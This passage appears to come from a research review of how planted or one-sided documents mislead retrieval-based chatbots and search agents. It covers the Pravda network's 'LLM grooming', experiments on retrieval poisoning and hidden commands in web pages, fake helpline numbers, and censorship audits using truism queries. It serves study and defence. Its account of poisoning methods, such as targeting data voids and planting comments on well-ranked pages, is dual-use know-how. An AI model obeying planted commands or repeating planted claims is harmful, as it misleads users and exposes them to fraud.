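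The assumption that the text is already in the index matters more. On the live web, somebody has to publish a page, a crawler has to find and store it, and a commercial search engine has to rank it above competing pages. The product may then refuse the question or recognise the claim as a known falsehood. The laboratory experiments skip most of these steps, so their figures are best read as estimates of what happens once a planted text is in the corpus and someone asks its target question.

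### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network may be the largest known attempt to reach chatbots this way. Its roughly 150 websites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. According to the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit concluded that the network probably aims to influence AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

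In March 2025 the company NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Its report *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) says that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of 450 answers, debunked them in 48.22% and did neither in 18.22%. One false claim was that Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine. When asked why he had banned it, six of the ten chatbots gave reasons.

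The 33% figure doesn't measure how often Pravda's pages caused a false answer. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda article with a false claim, and some of those answers debunked the claim. Since 33.55% of 450 is 151, at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, so some of those answers may have drawn on the network anyway. But Pravda copies its material from other outlets, and a chatbot could have found the same claims there. To isolate the network's effect, NewsGuard would have needed to know what the chatbots would have said without the Pravda sites.

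*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Misinformation Review in October 2025, offers a different explanation. A data void is a topic on which reputable sources have published little, so unreliable pages dominate the search results. The researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. They repeated each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern.

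| | NewsGuard | *LLMs grooming or data voids?* |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each as a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request for misinformation | 5 taken from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 closely matched to obscure Pravda stories |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
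| Answers that linked to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

The two audits are much closer on how often Pravda appeared than on how often a chatbot repeated a falsehood. Differences in the prompts explain some of the gap in repeated falsehoods. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed that the claim was true or were designed to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Such prompts fairly test what a propagandist could extract, but the results are a poor guide to what a curious reader would see.

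Differences in scoring probably explain more of the gap between the two studies' results. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while the Harvard study counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. Of the 34 answers in the Harvard study that cited Pravda, four used the citation to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which could easily lead a reader to think the claim might be true.

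The Harvard study's effective sample is smaller than its total of 416 answers. For three of the four chatbots, repeated runs of the same prompt gave a different verdict on the false claim only 3% to 4% of the time, so running a prompt eight times added little information beyond the first run. The prompts also included claims that the press had widely debunked, which lowers the average. The researchers call the work preliminary and say they can't rule out other explanations, such as chatbots inventing claims of their own.

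The researchers' best evidence for data voids is that citations varied with the prompt. The five prompts closely matched to Pravda stories produced 20 citations in 160 answers (12.5%), and NewsGuard's five prompts produced 14 in 160 (9%). The three widely debunked claims produced none in 96 answers. They argue that successful grooming would have put Pravda into answers on all kinds of topics.

This evidence counts against the idea that the network has changed what chatbots say about the war in general, but we can infer less from it about whether planting works. A retriever picks the best-matching pages it has, so planted pages should do best where genuine ones are scarce, and someone who understood this would target these data voids. Inventing a false story also creates a void. Before the rumour that Zelensky had banned Truth Social spread, no newspaper had any reason to write that he hadn't,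 so the first pages to match the question would have been the ones that spread the lie.

Both sides are explaining the same false answers to obscure questions, so they disagree mainly about blame and remedies. If the network is the problem, companies should block its sites, but if the problem is the gaps, somebody has to fund reporting that fills them. Blocking is cheaper, but NewsGuard points out that the network keeps adding domains and that the original sources would remain.

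### Newer evidence on where the pages end up

Claims from planted pages can also reach a corpus through a source the operator trusts. According to *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), Wikipedia contributors have repeatedly cited Pravda sites. A system that blocks every Pravda domain but retrieves from Wikipedia could still pick up a Pravda claim from an article that cites one of those sites, and the claim would appear to come from Wikipedia.

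In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Those pages are a tiny fraction of the billions in the archive, but they could be a large share of what exists on a narrow subject, such as alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine.

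Nobody has yet shown that these pages changed a model. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the pages existed. The model reproduced an article about biological laboratories by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, but it did not reproduce text from another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages.

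Some planted pages fail because crawlers can't capture their articles. DFRLab found that the websites of Glassbridge, a pro-China network, load their articles with a script that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it stored empty pages. Any retrieval system whose crawler works the same way would miss the articles too. Pravda's English site, by contrast, publishes a directory that helps crawlers find its pages.

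Pages like these can affect retrieval much sooner than training, because a page published this morning can be in an answer this afternoon.

### Planting tests on the live web

Small experiments, including Germain's hot-dog article, fit the same pattern. In an October 2026 experiment, AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week, while most of the other planted topics failed. A made-up term has no genuine pages to compete with, so whoever coins it supplies all the evidence. These results are far below the laboratory's 90%, as one would expect if competition matters.

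An attacker can plant text on a website that someone else runs, which is the subject of *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (June 2026). A comment under a popular article is on a page that already ranks well in search results, which makes the retrieval condition much easier to meet. The comment also gets past an allow-list that includes the site, because the filter checks the domain and not who wrote each paragraph. It reaches the model only if the system's text extractor keeps it.

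False support contacts, which came to light in September 2026, are a more directly harmful kind of planted claim. Someone who asks for a helpline number will probably call it at once, and may read out a password or card number to whoever answers. Other sources are unlikely to dispute the fake number, since pages with the right one rarely warn readers about fakes.

Luo and colleagues' planted product pages won the top recommendation in up to 28% of reports, which puts their result between those of the field tests and the laboratory tests. The planted pages had to compete with many genuine ones, but the attack still worked often enough to be worth a seller's time.

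### Estimating exposure

An operator can estimate how exposed a system is by working through one question at a time:

exposure = P(a planted text enters the corpus) × P(it reaches the top-k) × P(the model adopts its claim)

Each probability is conditional on the previous step having happened. Bringing any one of the three close to zero is enough to protect the answer.

The operator can take a sample of real questions, trace the top-k passages to their sources, and sort those sources by who can add text to them. Anyone can write on the open web, in forums and in comments. Wikipedia has editors who remove bad changes, but Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of its documents. Every employee with upload rights can add text to a company's own files, and perhaps so can suppliers and customers whose documents or emails the system indexes. The probability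 of a planted document is near zero only in an archive that outsiders can't change, such as a signed copy of a regulator's decisions.

The threat from planted passages depends on how much genuine material competes with them. The question about Tarvelin and the liver has five relevant passages, with scores of 0.80, 0.77, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.69. Suppose an outsider plants three passages that each score 0.78. With k = 3, the evidence set contains the hospital registry and two planted passages, and leaves out the regulator's warning. With k = 8, it contains all five genuine passages and the three planted ones. But if someone asks for the number of a Tarvelin patient helpline and no genuine page gives one, the planted passages are the only relevant evidence, however large k is.

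| Question | k | Planted passages in the evidence set | Relevant genuine passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver damage | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Liver damage | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Patient helpline | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Patient helpline | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The operator should count only relevant passages. In the last row, five of the eight passages are about something else. They make the evidence set look mostly genuine but contain no evidence against the number.

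An operator can test the effect of planted passages on a copy of the corpus that no user can reach. The operator chooses a question, adds one, three and then five harmless passages that give a false answer to it, and records how many reach the top-k and whether the model's answer changes. A question whose answer changes after one passage needs attention before a question that takes five.

Published rates can stand in until the operator has run this test. For liver damage with k = 8, five of the eight passages are genuine, which is close to the two-thirds row in the AuthChain experiment. There, GPT-4o gave the false answer 8% of the time for plain documents and 44% of the time for documents that claimed authority. For the helpline, where nothing competes, PoisonedRAG's results suggest about 90%. If an outsider has a 10% chance of getting the texts into the corpus in a given year, and they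 always reach the top-k, the estimates are:

- liver damage: 0.10 × 1 × 0.08 = 0.8% for plain documents, and 0.10 × 1 × 0.44 = 4.4% for documents that claim authority
- patient helpline: 0.10 × 1 × 0.90 = 9%

The 10% is a guess, so these figures are better for comparing questions than for predicting how often an attack will succeed. The adoption rates are also uncertain, because a current model may resist planted claims better than GPT-4o did. But the AuthChain experiment used facts that an older model had already learned, and a model that learned nothing about Tarvelin in training has nothing to check the claim against.

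The estimate also changes over time. A new drug may have two pages about it in its first week and two hundred a year later, so the operator should repeat the count for products, people and events that have just appeared. Until enough genuine pages exist, the safest source for a fact such as a helpline number is a record the operator maintains itself.

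## Measuring how models reason from distorted evidence

The damage from a distorted evidence set depends on how the model reasons from it once it reaches the prompt. To measure this, researchers ask one model the same question several times and change only the documents. To test the question about Tarvelin and the liver, they could ask it first with no documents, then with a balanced set (the warnings A and B plus two reassuring passages), and then with the one-sided set C, D and E.

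Without documents, the model answers from training alone, so any difference from that answer shows the documents' effect. The balanced set is needed because adding documents can change an answer regardless of which side they support. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) found that Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time when it had no documents. The refusals disappeared once the prompt contained arguments, even when each side had the same number. Without the balanced set, this change could have been mistaken for an effect of one-sided arguments.

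Researchers use four main measures:

- Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly.
- The flip rate is the share of questions on which the documents change its answer.
- Stated confidence is the number the model gives when asked how sure it is.
- Abstention is the share of questions on which it declines to choose.

Accuracy can stay the same even when documents change many of a model's answers. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right without documents. If the documents then turn 15 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right, accuracy is still 70%, but the flip rate is 30%.

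Most experiments use false documents, while a filter or a ranking rule usually leaves documents that are true but one-sided. Results for false documents may not hold for one-sided ones, because a model can sometimes reject a false claim if it learned the truth in training, but a one-sided set may contain no false claims.

### True but one-sided evidence

Triedman and Shmatikov's test is one of the few to use one-sided arguments that were not written to deceive a model. They took 107 debates from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that collects cited arguments on US controversies. They ran five models on every debate and four more on the ten debates on which the first five disagreed most. Each model saw no arguments, arguments for only one side, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both.

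Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues when given no arguments. It favoured removal every time when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when given only arguments against. A single dissenting argument weakened the opposition more than the support. The model still favoured removal 93.3% of the time with three arguments for and one against, but opposed it only 59.4% of the time with three against and one for.

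The models' stances did not shift this much on every issue. Triedman and Shmatikov score each model from 0 to 100 by adding up the shifts that reversed its usual stance, and the five models averaged between 5 and 7. The scale understates how readily the models changed stance, since a model that began entirely on one side and always followed the majority of the arguments would score only 33. Even so, the models seem to have kept their usual stance on most issues.

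A single dissenting document can sharply change a model's answer. When Llama 3.1 405B saw only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, it judged the law harmful every time. When the set included one argument in favour, it did so only 6.7% of the time. The model may already have favoured the law and needed only one argument to return to that view. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single argument moved their answers by more than 50 percentage points. A filter that removes every dissenting document may therefore do far more harm than one that removes only some of them.

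True statements can also suggest something false. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) took 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter. For each rumour, GPT-4.1-mini picked true material about the event and arranged it into a series of posts that hinted at the rumour without stating it as fact. Another model summarised the posts and gave its confidence before being shown the rumour, then judged whether the posts supported it.

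One series of posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the start of the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo and later reported his death. The reading model accepted that he was the first victim, though no post gave the order of the deaths. Its own summary included a confidence of 0.92. Across 14 models, the average acceptance rate was 74.4% for proprietary models and 70.3% for open-weight ones.

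Those rates probably overstate how much the posts changed what the models believed. In the main test, Hu and colleagues did not include a condition without posts, and they counted a rumour as accepted even if the model already believed it. Some hints also came close to stating the rumour directly. For the rumour that a Germanwings flight vanished from radar at 9:39, the posts reported a lost signal and then a timestamp of 9:39.

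Having several copies of a model read the posts helped little. A majority vote of five copies still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models, and a judge that saw the posts and all five copies' reports accepted 58% to 70%. The five copies had read the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence.

### When retrieval makes answers worse

Ordinary web writing mixes slanted truths with mistakes. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGuard, a test built from 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Its corpus was 16,331 Reddit documents found by searching for the claims. Eight models had to label each claim true or false, and the table gives the accuracy of five of them.

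| Model | No documents | Best match | Five best matches | Only misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 36.8% |

All eight models did worse with retrieval than without it. The drop ranged from under one percentage point for o4-mini to 12 for DeepSeek-R1 with five documents. One model correctly labeled a claim about 2010 as true, but changed its answer when given a post about the start of the COVID pandemic, failing to account for the difference in years.

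The last column is the least informative, although it looks the most alarming. Zeng and colleagues labelled a document misleading if GPT-4, given only that document, got the verdict wrong, so the column mostly shows that documents that fool GPT-4 also fool other models. The middle columns don't have this problem, but they do depend on the corpus, in which only 16% of the documents helped GPT-4 reach the right verdict and 72% were unrelated to the claim. The result is a warning about retrieving from forums, and a corpus of official records might well raise accuracy.

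The researchers say the misleading posts distort facts more through framing and omission than through outright falsehood. They did not sort true posts from false ones, though, so RAGuard can't show which did more damage.

They also gave 64 claims to four people. The two non-experts did better with the documents, and the two experts did about equally well with or without them. This suggests that people can make better use of such posts than models can, but four people are too few to establish it.

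### Training knowledge against the documents

When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model has to favour one or the other. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the operator's instructions affect that choice. They took passages that supported the right answer and edited one statement in each to support a wrong answer. A strict instruction told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. A soft instruction let the model rely on its own knowledge when the documents conflicted with that knowledge.

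In one example, the model correctly answered "Tomb Raider" without documents, but the edited passage pointed to "Uncharted". The model kept its answer under the soft instruction and switched under the strict one.

The main measure is the misleading rate:

misleading rate = questions on which the model switches to the planted answer / questions it answers correctly without documents

If a model gets 160 questions right without documents and then gives the planted answer to 40 of them, the rate is 25%. The rate excludes questions the model already got wrong, so it counts only correct answers that became wrong. The table gives the results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the false statement within the passage.

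| Systems | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Seven large models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four models trained by trial and error to search | 48.0% | 37.6% |

The strict instruction more than doubled the rate for the large models. It didn't help them when the passages were accurate, since they got about 90% of questions right under either instruction. In a separate test of 500 questions on two models with 8 billion parameters, the strict instruction made false passages turn more right answers wrong, but it didn't clearly increase how many wrong answers accurate passages corrected. Many operators tell a model to answer only from its documents so that it won't invent things. These results suggest that this instruction also makes the model more likely to be misled by false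 documents.

The search-trained models had the highest rates even when they were free to disagree. Their training may have taught them to depend on retrieved text, but Zhou and colleagues didn't compare the same model before and after such training. A similar test on medical exam questions gave the same order, with soft rates of 11.1%, 23.4% and 40.1% in English.

A model can also rely too much on its training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes models that soften a document's "confirmed" to "claims" or add their own corrections. These changes protect readers from a planted falsehood, but they also misrepresent a sound new study that contradicts older knowledge.

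One approach, used in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), is to have the model report the documents' content and its own knowledge to the reader separately, with a confidence attached, and state whether the two conflict. This can expose a conflict only if the model learned something about the subject in training.

### Counting documents instead of weighing them

Repetition should not count as extra evidence. In the earlier example with ten documents, three independent supporting documents raised the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.93. Three rewordings of one supporting document should raise it only to 0.70, as that document would alone.

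Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested whether models make this distinction. The test used real web passages on 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. On a sample of 200 questions, each model read up to ten passages that all opposed the answer it had given without documents. The passages were either different from one another or rewordings of a single passage. The table shows how often the models changed their answers (the flip rate).

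| Model | Different passages | Rewordings of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

For Llama, different passages worked better than repetition when there were only one or two, but repetition overtook them as the number grew. Naphade concludes that models mistake repetition for consensus. Differences in text quality could also explain the result. About three-quarters of the web passages were weak evidence, and one that counted as a "no" on diamond mining was a bibliography entry. A GPT-4o model wrote the rewordings, which may have been clearer than a second or third passage from the web. Rewording the different passages too would have made the comparison fairer.

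The models changed their answers less often when they started with one passage on each side. In that setting, different passages became more persuasive to Llama than repeated ones, though smaller models still sometimes favoured repetition. The manufacturer with twenty similar pages would therefore gain most if its pages also pushed the hospital's warning out of the evidence set.

Naphade also reports that the passages influence larger models less, but the evidence is mixed. Llama's probability of answering "yes" shifted by an average of only 0.0074, yet the full set of passages flipped 12.1% of its answers. This average nearly equals the difference between Llama's average probabilities with and without the passages, so increases and decreases may have cancelled out.

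To find which document most influenced a model's answer, an auditor can remove one document at a time and see how much the answer changes. Asking the model is less reliable. When Naphade asked Llama which document mattered most, it named the right one on 26% of questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing.

Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, propose a score based on how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. They call this variation semantic entropy, or H:

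influence of document i = H(answers with all documents) − H(answers with document i alone)

If the answers have an entropy of 1.8 with all the documents and 0.5 with one document alone, that document scores 1.3, the difference between the two. The poisoned document scored highest 86% of the time in tests where one of five documents was poisoned and the model had answered wrongly. Asking the model did nearly as well, at 73% to 87%, probably because one false document among accurate ones is easy to pick out.

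The first term is the same for every document, so the ranking depends only on the second. The score picks out the document that, on its own, makes the model most consistent. An auditor still has to read it, because it could just as well be the one decisive true document.

### How search agents go wrong

A search agent has more chances both to go wrong and to recover. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) added one unreliable page to an agent's first set of real search results. They wrote 300 test cases in five categories, including misinformation, advertising and hidden commands, and tested 17 models, each in up to three agent designs.

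GPT-4.1 mini produced the unsafe result in 90.5% of runs when it had to answer from one set of search results. The rate fell to 77.8% when it could call the search tool itself, and to 57.4% in a design that breaks up the question and checks for gaps. Much of the improvement came from searching more. When the tool-calling version had to use nine searches, its rate was 36.7%, compared with 74.3% when it could stop early. The bad page appeared only in the first search, so an attacker who could affect every search would probably succeed more often.

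Misinformation was more effective than hidden commands. In the simplest design, it succeeded in 72.9% of runs on average, compared with 55.3% for hidden commands. GPT-5 with tool calling never followed a hidden command, but other kinds of bad page still misled it.

These rates measure how easily a bad page misleads an agent, but Dong and colleagues point out that they don't show how often this happens in real use. The researchers kept only cases that had already fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B, and set them after the models' training ended, so the models had little knowledge to check the pages against. In a test with ordinary search results, turning search on changed Qwen3-8B's yes-or-no answer to 46 of 1,000 health questions. Many of the changes made it more accepting of risky or unproven treatments.

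The final answer alone doesn't show where an agent went wrong. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) recorded each step ten models took in invented worlds of 19 to 29 short documents. The worlds were invented so that no model could know the answer from training. In one experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The table shows how many percentage points each measure fell compared with asking the same question without the suggestion. Counter-evidence means documents that support the right answer.

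| Model | Accuracy | Found counter-evidence | Opened counter-evidence | Main point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | Searching |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | Searching |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | Choosing what to open |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | After reading |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | After reading |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | After reading |

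The suggestion had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Luna put the suggested name in its query more often, and the search tool, which matched keywords, then returned pages about the wrong person. Someone who asks an assistant to confirm that Tarvelin is safe for the liver could filter their own evidence in the same way, if the assistant searches for "Tarvelin safe liver" and retrieves press releases.

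Xiao and Yu also swapped the order of two search results, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Putting the wrong one first raised the rate of wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full and didn't have to search, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect. Naphade had found a small effect of order in prompts. Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the passage supporting it came first. Order seems to matter most when it determines which search results an agent opens.

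When the wrong result came first, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in 43% of the runs in which it didn't open the right document and was misled in none of the 58 runs in which it did. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer 66% of the time even after opening the right document.

Abstention makes the models harder to compare. GLM-5 had the smallest detected order effect, but it declined to choose in 89% of runs. In the example world that Xiao and Yu describe, two documents support the wrong answer and three support the right one, so an agent that has read one of each has little reason to choose. Scoring that only rewards a choice would penalise that agent for abstaining, even though abstaining is the better reasoning.

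An unproductive start can also keep an agent from changing course. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in every run when it started from scratch, in 87% of runs after ten irrelevant steps, and in 23.5% after ten steps along a dead end. Seven of the other eight models also switched less often after the dead end than after irrelevant steps, though the differences were much smaller.

All of these documents were invented, and some supported wrong answers, so these experiments test false evidence. An agent could also fail to search or to open documents when the pages are true but one-sided, because these failures happen before it has read the other side.

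### Whether newer models resist better

Newer and larger models generally do better against false documents, though not in every respect. Under the soft instruction, the misleading rate on TriviaQA was 8.3% for GPT-5.6 and 5.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 26.0% for Llama 3 8B. In the SafeSearch cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling had the lowest rate, 4.6%. But both GPT-5.6 models lost over 40 points when a user made a wrong suggestion. Opus 5 ignored the suggestion, but its rate of wrong answers rose by 26 points when the wrong result came first.

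There is much less evidence on true but one-sided documents. Triedman and Shmatikov tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the newest model in the rumour experiment was Claude Haiku 4.5. Models' gains against false documents may not carry over, because an accurate but one-sided document contains no falsehoods for a model to recognise.

Resisting retrieved documents isn't always good either. A model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on a test with false documents, but it would also ignore a regulator's new warning. A fair test needs cases where the documents are right and the model is wrong, as well as the reverse.

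### Whether a warning helps

General warnings seem to help little. The RAGuard prompts included a warning that the documents might be unrelated or wrong, and accuracy still fell. A reminder about unreliable websites also had little effect in SafeSearch. When Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini separately to find the unreliable pages, it found 44.2%, so some models can recognise a bad page yet still use it in an answer.

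Instructions to do something specific had larger but uneven effects. Xiao and Yu told agents to search for evidence against their leading answer after the user had suggested a wrong one. Accuracy rose by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next, but fell by 10.5 for MiniMax M2.5, even though it opened more counter-evidence. Operators should therefore test such an instruction on their own model before relying on it.

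When a checking program found no single post that directly supported a claim, Hu and colleagues warned the model of this in the prompt and also let it answer "uncertain". Across four models, accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 points with real names and by 5.6 to 13.7 points with invented ones. Because they introduced the warning and the extra option together, the experiment can't show which one helped.

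Some of that gain may be plain caution. The test had 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and "uncertain" counted as correct for a rumour, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 66%. With the warning and invented names, the four models scored between 68% and 77%.

None of these instructions told a model how its documents were selected. An operator can test the effect of this information on the Tarvelin question by giving the model passages C, D and E twenty times without a note and twenty times with a note that the search covered only the manufacturer and a pharmacy. The model should express less confidence that the drug is safe when it gets the note. The operator should then repeat the test with a complete set of sources and a note that says so, to check that the model isn't just becoming more cautious whenever it gets a note.

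## Testing from outside whether evidence has been withheld

Usually only the operator knows how a system selected its documents, so a note explaining the selection usually has to come from the operator. Users, publishers and outside auditors can only ask questions and read the answers and citations, which limits what they can find out. The argument for this limit does not come from any of the studies discussed below.

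Take two assistants with the same retriever, model and instructions. Assistant 1 has a corpus of a million documents and a block-list that removes 1,000 of them before every search. Assistant 2 has no filter, but its crawler never collected those 1,000 documents. Let C be the full corpus, F(C) the part that the block-list admits, and R(q, X) the passages that the retriever picks from a corpus X for question q. Whatever the question, both assistants retrieve the same passages:

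R(q, F(C))

Their models therefore read the same prompt and have the same chance of giving any particular answer. An auditor could ask ten million questions without learning which assistant has the block-list. To find out, the auditor needs information from inside the system, such as the operator's records or a proof of what it retrieved.

The argument holds only for a fixed filter, which removes the same documents for every question, and only if the filter acts before ranking. If it acts after the system has picked its top five passages, the model will get only three or four for some questions, and an auditor who sees the source lists may notice. Outside knowledge also helps the auditor. If the operator advertises that its assistant covers the drug regulator's website, but no answer ever cites that site, the advertisement is probably wrong.

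Even then, the auditor doesn't know why the site is missing. The reason matters because a crawler that fails on random websites distorts the remaining evidence far less than a rule that removes bad news.

A filter that depends on the question is easier to detect. Suppose the regulator has one page listing the liver risks of ten drugs, and an assistant cites it for nine but never for Tarvelin. The page must be in the corpus, so a smaller corpus cannot explain its absence from the Tarvelin answers. Ranking could explain it, because other pages may match the Tarvelin question better. To rule that out, the auditor needs a query for which any unfiltered system would return results.

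### Truism queries on Chinese search platforms

Researchers call such a query a truism. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) used truisms to test eight search platforms available in China: the web search engines Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft Bing; the social platforms Weibo, Douyin, Bilibili and Baidu Zhidao; and the online shop Jingdong.

Some of these platforms return nothing for a sensitive query, which Citizen Lab calls hard censorship. Under soft censorship, a platform returns results only from authorised sources. On the web search engines, these sources are mostly Chinese government sites and approved news outlets, and on Weibo and Douyin they are verified accounts. Users are less likely to notice soft censorship because the results page looks normal.

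To test whether Baidu softly censors the name of the tennis player Peng Shuai (彭帅), who accused a former vice-premier of sexual assault in 2021, the researchers would build the query like this:

1. Put the name in brackets after a minus sign, -(彭帅), which asks for pages that do not contain it.
2. Add site:microsoft.com, which limits the results to Microsoft's website. The site is popular and accessible in China, but a censor is unlikely to have authorised it.
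3. Search for site:microsoft.com -(彭帅). This asks for any page on Microsoft's website that doesn't mention Peng, and there are a great many.
4. If Baidu returns nothing, its filter must have reacted to the name.

The test for hard censorship replaced microsoft.com with com.cn, an ending that many Chinese websites share. A name is softly censored if searching for it returns results from com.cn sites but none from microsoft.com.

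Citizen Lab tested search platforms for censorship using truisms, which are queries that should always return results, so an empty response suggests filtering. On Baidu, the researchers searched for pages that did not contain a sensitive name. Baidu's filter scans the query for the name and ignores the minus sign, while its search engine applies it. Bing's filter ignored excluded words, so there they searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the sensitive name. Some platforms occasionally returned nothing for an uncensored truism and then returned results on a second try, so Citizen Lab tested each apparent rule twice more, waiting an hour each time, before counting it.

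**Finding the words responsible.** A truism can contain a long piece of text, so an empty result doesn't show which part triggered the filter. Citizen Lab's software finds that part by bisection, repeatedly halving the range it has to search. Given 64 characters, it tests the first 32. If those trigger the filter, it tests the first 16, and if they don't, it tests the first 48. About six tests locate the last character of a triggering word, and about six more locate the first. The software then tests that word alone. If the word doesn't trigger the filter by itself, the rule must also require another word, and the software searches for it in the earlier text.

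Finding the exact words that trigger censorship can reveal a different motive from the one an auditor expects. After Justin Trudeau and Xi Jinping argued in public in 2022, a journalist noticed that Weibo was censoring "potato", which resembles a Chinese nickname for Trudeau. Weibo censored the word because it contains "pot", slang for marijuana. It also softly censored the Hong Kong musician DoughBoy, because his name contains the letters "ghB", and GHB is an illegal drug.

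The researchers ran 505,903 keywords from other Chinese censorship lists through the platforms and found 60,774 different rules. Douyin blocked their testing before they could finish, so its rules are not in that total. They also tested the names of 18,863 well-known people from Wikipedia. At least one platform censored 1,054 of them, and 449 of those names were only soft-censored, which checking for empty results pages would have missed.

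Citizen Lab replaced microsoft.com with 326 other domains, one at a time, to map which sites each search engine had authorised for 83 sensitive names. Bing allowed the same 92 domains for every name. Baidu mainly used two lists, of 70 and 301 domains, and Sogou used four, the shortest of which had 13.

The number of rules is a poor guide to how much a platform censors. Baidu had 559 soft rules containing the character for Xi's surname, while Bing had a single rule that covered every query containing that character. The result of a test can also depend on where it is run. Citizen Lab's *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* reports that only Bing limited its censorship to users in mainland China, so a test of Bing from Toronto would have found no censorship.

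Truisms detect filters that react to the query, but not posts that Weibo deleted before anyone searched, because deletion only makes the corpus smaller.

Bisection also assumes that the censor uses a list of forbidden words. On Bing, it produced four hard-censorship rules that made no sense, one of which was mostly the word "you" repeated. Citizen Lab suspects that the test queries had triggered a machine-learning classifier trained to detect searches for pornography. A classifier evaluates the whole query, so it can censor one even when no particular words are responsible.

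### What carries over to chatbots

Citizen Lab suggested asking chatbots similar questions and gave an example from the AI researcher Gary Marcus. When asked what religion the first Jewish president of the United States would have, ChatGPT replied that nobody could predict it. The question needs no documents, so the reply exposes a rule about answers rather than missing evidence. To test retrieval, an auditor must ask a question that should bring up a known source, then look for that source in the list of pages the chatbot consulted. The answer alone isn't enough, because a chatbot that finds nothing can still answer from its training.

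The logic of the truism still holds, but it no longer gives certainty, because a chatbot writes its own search queries and may drop the sensitive name or the minus sign before the query reaches any filter. If the service shows its queries, the auditor can keep only the runs whose queries still contain the name.

Sampling causes more trouble because a chatbot's sources vary from run to run, so the auditor has to replace each search with a batch of runs. If an unfiltered chatbot would consult the source 80% of the time, the probability of three misses in a row is only 0.8%. At 20%, it takes 21 misses to get the probability below 1%, so a bisection with 12 steps would need 252 runs.

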